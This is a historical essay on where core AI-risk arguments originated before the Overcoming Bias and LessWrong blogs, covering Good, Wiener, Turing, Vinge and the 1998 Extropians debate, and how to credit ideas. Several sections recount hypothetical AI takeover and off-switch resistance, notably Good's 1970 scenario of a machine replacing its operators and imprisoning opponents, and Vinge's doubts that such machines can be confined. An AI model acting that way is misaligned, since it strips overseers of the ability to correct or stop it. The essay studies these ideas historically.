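# Where the main AI risk ideas came from before the rationalist blogs, and how to credit them

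## The blogs, the earlier writers, and what it means to originate an idea

Overcoming Bias and LessWrong are two blogs about human reasoning and its errors. Between late 2006 and about 2012, they also introduced many readers to the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and end human life. Much of that argument was older than the blogs. The statistician I. J. Good had published parts of it by 1959, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in papers from the late 1990s onward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two main writers on Overcoming Bias, had worked out much of it on mailing lists and in institute papers before the blog existed. To separate what the blogs originated from what they passed on, we need the dates and a definition of what it means to originate an idea.

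### The institutions and their dates

The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page dates the blog's first posts to 20 November 2006. Three days later a notice on another site, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), named five of the people behind it: the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky. (Transhumanists favour using technology to take people beyond their present biological limits.) The notice placed the blog within the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), Bostrom founded the institute in 2005. Hanson became a research associate there at about the time the blog began. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but by its own account Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

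AI was officially a minor topic. The declared theme was overconfidence, wishful thinking and other habits that distort beliefs, and the LessWrong Wiki's list of usual topics ends with "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then".

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and added his old posts from the blog Overcoming Bias. An idea credited to LessWrong may therefore have first appeared on Overcoming Bias. The essays, arranged by theme into a reading order and later turned into a book, are known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Overcoming Bias*, an index page to the posts, calls the material heavily interdependent and includes a graph of which posts depend on which. This makes an argument harder to date, because its premises can appear in posts written well before the one that draws the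 conclusion.

The organisation behind the blogs, the Singularity Institute, was older than they were. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, in July according to pedrochaves's wiki article *History of AI Risk Thought*. The institute set out to build safe advanced AI itself and only later made the dangers its main focus. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Two mailing lists also came before the blogs. Yudkowsky ran one, SL4, for discussing advanced AI and its consequences. The other, the Extropians list, was a transhumanist forum where Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all wrote. Muehlhauser (2012) dates its start to 1991 in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk posted on LessWrong. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and Muehlhauser thought the public archive started in 1998. A reader who copied the archive later found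 posts from 1996 and 1997, but there is still almost no public record of the list's first five years or so. An idea from this circle may therefore be older than its earliest public record.

### Five claims and the texts that carried them

The claims whose origin is in question are these:

- A machine that is good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one again, until machine ability had left human ability far behind.
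- A machine can be extremely capable without sharing any human goal.
- Almost any goal gives a machine that pursues it a reason to stay in existence and to gather resources.
- Human values are so hard to write down that a machine following our instructions exactly could still produce something we would hate.
- The possible losses include the extinction of humanity.

People have accepted some of these claims and rejected others. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, as Burden describes him, predicted that runaway progress would arrive in 2045 and expected humans to stay in control of it, so he accepted something close to the first claim but wasn't alarmed by it. Each claim therefore needs separate credit, because a writer who deserves credit for the idea of runaway self-improvement may have said nothing about values.

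The table lists the main texts up to the year LessWrong opened, along with the opening of each blog. Worries about machines supplanting people go back much further; Muehlhauser's timeline starts with Samuel Butler in 1863, then covers Karel Čapek's robots, John von Neumann and Alan Turing. Good's 1959 text is a sensible place to begin because it is the earliest in which Muehlhauser finds both the idea of machines designing better machines and a warning about the aims we give them.

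| Year | Author | Text | What it is known for here | Author among the named founders of Overcoming Bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* | An "explosion" of machine design | No |
| 1965 | Good | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | The term "intelligence explosion" | No |
| 1970 | Good | *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* | Why an off switch may fail | No |
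| 1993 | Vinge | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | The Singularity | No |
| 1998 | Bostrom | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | A forecast of arrival | Yes |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | *Creating Friendly AI* | Goals that stay benevolent | Yes |
| 2002 | Bostrom | *Existential Risks* | Extinction risks as a class | Yes |
| 2003 | Bostrom | *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | The paperclip maximiser | Yes |
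| 2004 | Yudkowsky | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | Which values to give an AI | Yes |
| Nov. 2006 | – | Overcoming Bias opens | – | – |
| 2008 | Omohundro | *The Basic AI Drives* | Survival and resources as common subgoals | No |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* | A book chapter on AI risk | Yes |
| Mar. 2009 | – | LessWrong opens | – | – |

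The last column is hard to interpret. Nine of the eleven texts appeared before Overcoming Bias did, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were both named as founders of the blog, wrote five of those nine. An idea that Yudkowsky put in an institute paper in 2004 and repeated in a post in 2008 may very well have originated with a blog author, even though it did not originate on the blogs.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) shows how closely the blogs and the earlier writers overlapped. Yudkowsky wrote it for a book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković, and the draft is dated 31 August 2006 and carries the Singularity Institute's name. Less than three months later, Yudkowsky and one of the book's editors were helping to launch a blog on cognitive bias. If a 2007 post makes a point that is already in the draft, the blog relayed it, but nobody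 took it from anyone else. Credit for the blogs as places of publication is therefore separate from credit for the people who wrote on them, and a person can deserve much more credit than the blogs do.

### Four kinds of credit

"Who came up with it?" usually combines several questions: who first stated the idea, who first argued for it, who gave it the name that stuck, and who introduced most people to it. The first two are often different people, and the third and fourth may be different again.

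People could credit different sources for the claim that AI systems will seek survival and resources. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that spreads between computers, improves its own intelligence and, in Muehlhauser's reading, comes to seek self-preservation and resources as means to its ends. A novel can show one program doing this without giving any reason to expect it of others. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave the general reason that a system can't achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it no longer exists. Bostrom later named the pattern instrumental convergence, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), praised by Bill Gates and Elon Musk, brought it to a public that hadn't read the earlier texts. Someone who met the idea on LessWrong in 2010 might credit yet another source.

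Here, the originator of an idea is the first person known to have stated it with an argument for it. Earlier statements may be lost, since some years of the Extropians list are missing. Requiring an argument excludes novelists who only depicted a disaster that others later developed a theory about, though this is somewhat unfair to those who thought carefully about their plots. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead made a similar distinction in 1916 between coming near to a true theory and grasping its precise application. The passage is reprinted in *Stigler's Law of Eponymy*, an entry on the medical education site LITFL.

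The name attached to an idea is a poor guide to its origin. Burden traces the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper, which uses the phrase, though Muehlhauser quotes the same reasoning from Good six years earlier, with the word "explosion" already in it. Good gets the credit either way, but originators often don't. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler stated this as a law: "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." He credited the idea to the sociologist Robert K. Merton, so the law is an example of itself. It applies only loosely to AI risk, where hardly any ideas are named after a person. The nearest equivalent is calling something "a LessWrong argument". Stigler's law is a reason to distrust that label as evidence of origin, but it doesn't show who should be credited instead.

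On one view, getting an idea widely heard matters a lot. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that making a discovery is not enough to bring it into public knowledge. Many findings are published, go unnoticed, and have no effect until someone else makes them again. Merton called the later restatement redundant but not superfluous. The surgeon Mark Ravitch, also quoted by LITFL, went further in 1979, arguing that a physician who persuades colleagues to adopt a procedure matters more to medicine than the one who devised it earlier and persuaded nobody.

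Ravitch's standard suits surgery better than it suits arguments about future machines. Surgeons can count how many patients recover, so a procedure's wide adoption is some evidence that it works. In 2008 nobody could check claims about superintelligence that way, and an argument could spread because it was sound or because it was well written. Reaching readers was a real achievement of the blogs, but a separate one from having had the idea.

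### Relaying or rediscovering?

If a post from 2008 makes a point that Good made in 1970, the writer may have got it from Good, directly or through others, or may have thought of it independently. Merton's work is a reason not to assume the writer got it from Good. By 1922 sociologists had listed some 150 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, and Merton held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. When the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are looking at a problem, several of them tend to arrive at the same answer, and by the 1990s plenty of clever people were thinking about what computers might become.

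Whether these writers reached their ideas independently affects how much their agreement counts as evidence, as well as who gets credit. Merton noted that independent discoveries tend to confirm one another, but allowed that people sometimes arrive at the same error independently. If Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky each reached the same conclusion unaided, their agreement is some evidence for it, but it adds much less if two of them had read the third. When a commenter doubted that compiling the timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser gave as one reason that the history can help show how often people come to such conclusions on their own.

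Four sorts of evidence help to decide, and all of them leave gaps.

Dates can rule out borrowing from a later text, but they can't show that a writer saw an earlier one. Ideas also circulate before they are published. Yudkowsky's chapter on bias was in draft in 2006, and anyone with the draft could have used it before the book came out in 2008.

A citation is better evidence, because it proves that the writer knew of the earlier work by the time of writing, but it doesn't prove that the idea came from there. People often look for their predecessors afterwards. The timeline is an example. It dates from 2012, when the arguments were already familiar on LessWrong, and Muehlhauser reported finding no good idea in the old literature that he had not already met elsewhere. A missing citation is even weaker evidence of where an idea came from, particularly on a blog, where nobody expects a bibliography.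 It can also reflect whom a group reads. Merton quotes the psychiatrist J. L. Moreno complaining that a rival school had a technique of "quoting only each other". Moreno was a party to that quarrel, but a close circle of writers with a shared vocabulary can unintentionally hide what it took from outsiders in the same way.

Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote on the same mailing list for years, so it would take good evidence to show that any of them reached a shared idea in isolation from the others. Contact gave them the opportunity to borrow from one another, but it doesn't show whether they did or which way an idea moved. Merton gives a small example. The statistician W. Allen Wallis published a textbook in 1956 that numbered its tables by the page they appeared on, and then learned that a 1932 handbook had done the same. The handbook was almost certainly on a shelf in his office, left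 there by his predecessor. Wallis could not recall opening it, but he could not rule out that he had looked at it once, forgotten, and later thought of the system "fresh".

The strongest evidence of a link between two texts is a shared example too odd for two people to have invented separately. Gaetano Mosca, an Italian political theorist who believed that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his theory of ruling elites, pointed out that plagiarism is hard to prove in the social sciences because a borrower can keep the concept and change the words. But a borrower who changes the words tends to keep a peculiar example. Many people might independently imagine a machine with a worthless goal, but if the machine makes paperclips in both texts, they are almost certainly linked. The link may be indirect, through a third source such as a list post that neither writer mentions. An example can also spread without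 its argument, so a blogger who borrowed the paperclips may still have had new reasons for fearing such a machine.

Writers can misremember where their ideas came from. Merton uses the word cryptomnesia for mistaking a forgotten memory for a new idea, which can happen even with one's own work. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke in the night with the idea for the experiment that proved that nerves transmit signals chemically. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had set out the basic idea in full eighteen years before that night. Merton expected this to be more common in young fields, where people move quickly from one problem to the next, and AI risk was a very young field around 2000. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's later recollections of where an idea came from are useful evidence, but a dated text is stronger evidence.

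## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the warnings of his contemporaries

I. J. Good was Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes the two men discussing intelligent machines there. Some twenty years later Good gave runaway machine improvement its usual name, in one paragraph of a long paper about memory, meaning and artificial neural networks. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in four steps:

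- An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- Designing machines is one of those activities.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
- The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

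### What the argument assumes

The second step is that a very able machine can design abler ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual activity also outdoes them at designing machines. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that people can build a machine that fits the definition.

Good gave little support for that assumption. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since making people in the usual way was easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he didn't explain where the factor of two came from.

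Good's definition also means that the first ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human intellectually before it had designed a better machine. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow can still worry about that first machine.

The first round of improvement is easy to accept, because a machine that designs better than the people who built it should be able to improve on their work. An explosion also requires the later rounds to succeed, and their gains must not dwindle. If each new machine adds half as much ability as the one before it added, the gains run 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. Their sum never reaches 2, so the machines' ability would level off even though they kept improving forever.

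In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear material. Most are "subcritical", so an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical", and in these a single idea can grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that are supercritical when it comes to designing machines, and in 1965 he took it for granted that they would be.

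He also did not say how long each round would take. His account of the first machine suggests that the need for experiments could slow the process. He expected its builders to find the right settings by "successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment", and experiments can take time however fast the experimenter thinks. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were still disagreeing on Overcoming Bias about the speed.

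Good did answer one objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

The proviso about docility is close to circular. The machine is supposed to tell us how to control it, but we can rely on its advice only if it is already cooperative. Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph usually drop this clause, which makes Good sound more optimistic than he was.

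### The earlier versions

The idea is at least a few years older than the 1962 talks by Good to which Barrat dates it. In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM on the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns nerve cells and pattern recognition, but at the very end Good considered what would happen if the research succeeded. He predicted that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled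 the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

In this version, the machine only has to be good enough at design, whereas in the 1965 version it has to beat everyone at everything.

Good also made an argument about speed in the lecture, outside the famous paragraph. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so people would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued research that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. In later terms, he expected something like a hard takeoff and wanted to soften it. But his argument is about the arrival of useful machines and doesn't show that redesign would be fast after that.

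The safe date for Good's argument is 1959, but the idea may be older. In both 1962 and 1965 he cited his 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree as an earlier source for it, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline thought the review hinted at the intelligence explosion.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained more fully why he expected the machine to be possible. He suggested that the hard part was building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, we could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. We could educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then advance explosively, far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

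Here Good did consider that returns might run out. A brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he thought the best hope for explosive progress would be to breed human geniuses, who might then find a way past it for the machines. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed and didn't argue the point much further. An editorial note at the end of the chapter added that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The note's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection still holds up.

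In the chapter, Good is relaxed about control. He wanted the world eventually to have a single machine, under the United Nations, so that rival machines would not fight. If the Americans and the Russians each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government.

### Survival or extinction?

Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did little to defend it. He expected the machine to give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and thought that machines might solve the problems they caused as well as those created by "microbes and men". In the same passage, he cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and valued the machine at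 a million times that, or a "megakeynes", but granted that "the sign is uncertain". He also mentioned that the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Later writers drew on Good's paper. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might make the human race redundant. The first possibility repeats Good's opening line almost word for word. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993.

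In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. According to the extracts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he hoped that people would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving early justified starting, because the consequences would be so large.

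In the same paper, Good explained why we can't count on switching the machine off. The machine might first recommend its own operators, suggest good pay for them, and choose older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if ridicule failed, imprisoned or executed. The machine wouldn't need force until the last stage, as long as people took its advice. Good concluded that we must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as we should with politicians.

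He added an odd calculation about machines replacing us. If they couldn't be conscious, their society would be complex but pointless, because nobody would be there to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie" world a utility of zero and preferred it to societies where most people live in misery while a few live in luxury, which he gave a negative utility. The comparison leaves out everyone who might have lived well if humanity had survived.

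The 1970 paper seems to have had hardly any influence on writing about superintelligence before 2012, so a blogger who repeats its point about the off switch may well not have taken it from the paper.

In 1982, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* also quotes, Good asked whether we must solve the problems of philosophy before we can design an ethical machine. They were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, so he suggested that we might build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them. This proposal has the same flaw as the docility clause. The machine's answer to an ethical question is of little use until we can tell whether it is answering honestly, and the machine would already exist by the time we asked.

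Good's last known statement on the subject dates from 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He submitted a biographical note in the third person, but it was not read aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, later gave Barrat a copy. In the note, Good quoted the opening of his 1965 paper and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition meant that we could not stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

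The report that Good reversed his view is therefore credible, though it depends on one unpublished document made public by one author. Barrat was writing a book about the dangers of AI and had reason to welcome the document, but he quotes it, and the wording is hard to read any other way. He calls the change a U-turn, which fits the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper better than his work as a whole, since in 1959 Good had already named both extermination and Utopia as possible outcomes. His view of international rivalry changed more. In 1962 he expected American and Russian machines to merge peacefully, but he later came to think that competition between nations would defeat any attempt at control.

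### Von Neumann and Turing before him

The mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion a decade earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his lectures of 1948 and 1949, in which he discussed automata that build other automata. Simple automata can only build things simpler than themselves, but above a certain level of complexity, an automaton can copy itself or build something more complex. He described a "critical size" above which the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others of "higher potentialities than itself".

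Good used both "critical size" and "explosion" in 1959, and his lecture cites von Neumann, although for work on making reliable machines from unreliable parts. The shared words are weak evidence of borrowing, because any scientist after 1945 might have used the vocabulary of the atomic bomb, and Turing did too. The ideas also differ, since von Neumann's automata become more complex, whereas Good's machines become better at designing machines. In the passages quoted, von Neumann did not discuss what this would mean for people.

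In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) described how machines might learn. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and we should expect the machines at some stage "to take control". Turing's machines improve by learning and, unlike Good's, do not design their successors. Good knew Turing well and in 1962 cited his 1950 paper. Turing probably helped him develop his own version, though no text shows what ideas they exchanged.

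The business press had also reported this worry by the time Good's 1965 paper appeared. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) listed the public's fears, including that computers would become intelligent enough to push most people into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role". Novelists wrote about it too. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to guard people from harm take over every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. In Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a computer built for the Cold War arms race improves itself and seizes the planet.

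### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* had popularized the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was worried about much simpler devices. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from programs that learned to play checkers. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener wanted his readers to give up the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it.

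Wiener's argument depends on speed. A machine can finish its task long before we understand how it went about it, so we may discover a mistake in the purpose we gave it too late to prevent disaster. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a machine learned to fight a nuclear war from a war game whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points even as the country was destroyed. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

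None of this requires superhuman intelligence, only a machine that is fast, hard to stop and literal. But Wiener also discussed more intelligent machines, and his argument bears on Good's hope for a docile one. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Many a clever Greek slave, he reasoned, must have ended up running his Roman master's affairs. If Wiener was right, the better a machine meets Good's definition, the less likely it is to meet his proviso that it be docile. The analogy is shaky, though, because the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener doesn't explain where a machine would get them.

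Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM that learned from its games, attacked the warning in *Science* that September. In the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions, and that its apparent intentions are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

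This is a fair answer to the Greek slave example, but it does not address the bottle factory. The factory has no will either, and the problem lies in the instruction it faithfully carries out. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even support Wiener's case, because a programmer who chose the main goal may never have thought about the intermediate ones that follow from it. Samuel did not change his mind. In 1981, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed but wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

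Wiener's article later surprised a reader of LessWrong. The post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes the article's "strong overlap" with themes from the site's discussions of AI risk. The reader seems to be discovering a predecessor rather than acknowledging a known source, though one reader's surprise doesn't show what the site's main writers had read.

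### How much of the later argument Good had

Good explicitly made two of the five claims in his papers: the runaway, which he supported with an argument, and the possibility that humanity dies out. He stated both in 1959, so the blogs cannot have originated either.

Good anticipated only part of the claim that a machine can be extremely capable without sharing any human goal. He told his readers to give machines the right aim and to watch their motivation, which makes sense only if a capable machine could have the wrong aim. But he never argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, and his 1982 suggestion assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be willing to help us with ethics.

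Good came close to Omohundro's 2008 argument about survival and resources, but he didn't give the general reason behind it. The machine he described in 1970 protects its power supply with great cunning, but he doesn't explain why it would try to keep running. In 1962 he had treated self-preservation as a quirk that a machine might or might not have, writing that a "selfish" machine might refuse to design its replacement. Omohundro's reason applies even to a machine that isn't selfish.

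The largest gap concerns the difficulty of saying what we want. In 1959, Good treated "serving human beings" as an aim one could simply give to a machine, and he didn't ask what a machine might do in carrying it out. Wiener asked that question within months. The two had been in contact, as Good's lecture includes something Wiener had told him about the history of research on nerve cells. Yet Wiener illustrated the problem with fables and a factory example and did not analyse why human purposes are hard to state. Nor did he connect it to machines that design their own successors, where a mistake in the first machine's purpose could pass to all the later ones.

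## Vinge's Singularity and the Extropians list

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, came to the Singularity through a problem in his fiction. He liked to write about interstellar empires and wanted the science to be plausible. But he began to expect that people would create minds greater than their own before they built an interstellar empire, and he couldn't write realistically about characters he couldn't understand. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story he sold in the United States, was already about amplified intelligence. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense on a panel at an AI conference in 1982.

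The first printed statement came soon afterwards, in an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the key passage and has no earlier example. Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared this to the centre of a black hole. He concluded that a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

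That passage is about prediction and contains no warning. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky did give a warning in the early 1980s. He saw "the ultimate risk" in programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful, in words quoted by the mathematician Krešo Josić.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He gave four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers could "wake up", a large computer network could do so together with its users, people could be linked to computers so closely that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI, because people already have working minds to start from. He had hoped it would also be safer, but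 gave up that hope because humans were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years. His forecast depends mostly on the trend in computing power, which he took from *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He reported that most people at a workshop in August 1992 shared Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range. But he also expected the software to be tricky and thought that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had well surpassed the brain, and his range leaves little time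 for that.

A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. Vinge wrote that if they were right, the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and the Singularity might never happen.

Good had not said how long each round of redesign would take, but Vinge argued that the rounds would get shorter. Animals adapt largely by natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. People can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would accelerate progress again, including progress in making still more intelligent minds. Vinge's argument is an analogy with one earlier jump, from natural selection to human thought, and it ignores the experiments that faster thinking can't speed up.

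Vinge claimed that past the Singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled von Neumann speaking of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge quoted this, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself was concerned with the arrival of minds greater than ours.

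Vinge took the idea of a runaway from Good and kept his clause about docility. He complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to Good's 1965 paper but not to his warnings of 1959 and 1970.

Vinge may have found both men after he had the idea. In a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled looking for precursors when he prepared the NASA essay, about ten years after he began using the word. He also told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress reach the idea "for the most part independently". However, in a note in the 1993 essay, Vinge credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He clearly remembered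 hearing about it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it. Some of Good's thinking had therefore reached him long before 1982, though a rule about inferiors is very different from an argument about machines that design machines.

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. His argument is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against a ban that all countries agree on, because a rival could then get ahead only by cheating. Vinge didn't consider whether the other countries could detect the cheating.

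Vinge had little faith in safeguards either. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had accepted in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that superhuman machines were coming and threatened the human status quo. But he argued that people could use them safely by confining them or building in rules. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He also thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

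If all this failed, Vinge wrote, the physical extinction of humanity was "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening. Minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. Vinge arrived at these possibilities by thinking about how people treat animals. He didn't ask what a superhuman mind would want, so he gave readers good reason to fear losing control but little reason to expect extinction in particular.

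### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky were invited but did not comment. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, McCluskey and Hanson himself did, and Finney joined the open discussion. All five people named in the 2006 notice about Overcoming Bias had therefore taken part in a debate on the Singularity eight years before the blog opened.

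Many of the commentators attacked the claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable. In his replies, Vinge argued only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress that follows it will be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, and in 2003 he again called the post-Singularity world "intrinsically unknowable".

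Finney gave a good reason to prefer the weaker version. In one of the posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he answered the popular claim that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us by pointing out that insects manage rather well. Butterflies avoid people, while lice and cockroaches thrive around us. Insects don't grasp our thoughts, but they get the few things about us that matter to them right, and we might do the same with minds far above ours. Warnings about superintelligence depend on something like this being true, because we can't predict that such a mind will be dangerous if we can't predict anything about it.

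For Hanson the central issue was timing. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, granted that our descendants might well build superhuman AI at some point in the next billion years. Vinge expected it within decades, and a transformed world within a few years after that. Hanson read the argument about faster simulation as a claim that progress speeds up with the processors involved, and he made two objections based on economic growth:

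- Growth accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although human brains ran no faster.
- Computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up much.

Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking to affect the figures. He said their total power would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades and could later exceed it by a factor of millions. Hanson answered that even this might only give a doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney's reply weakens the objection about computers, since people were still doing nearly all the research in the twentieth century. But it also means that growth figures from before machines take over research can't count against Vinge.

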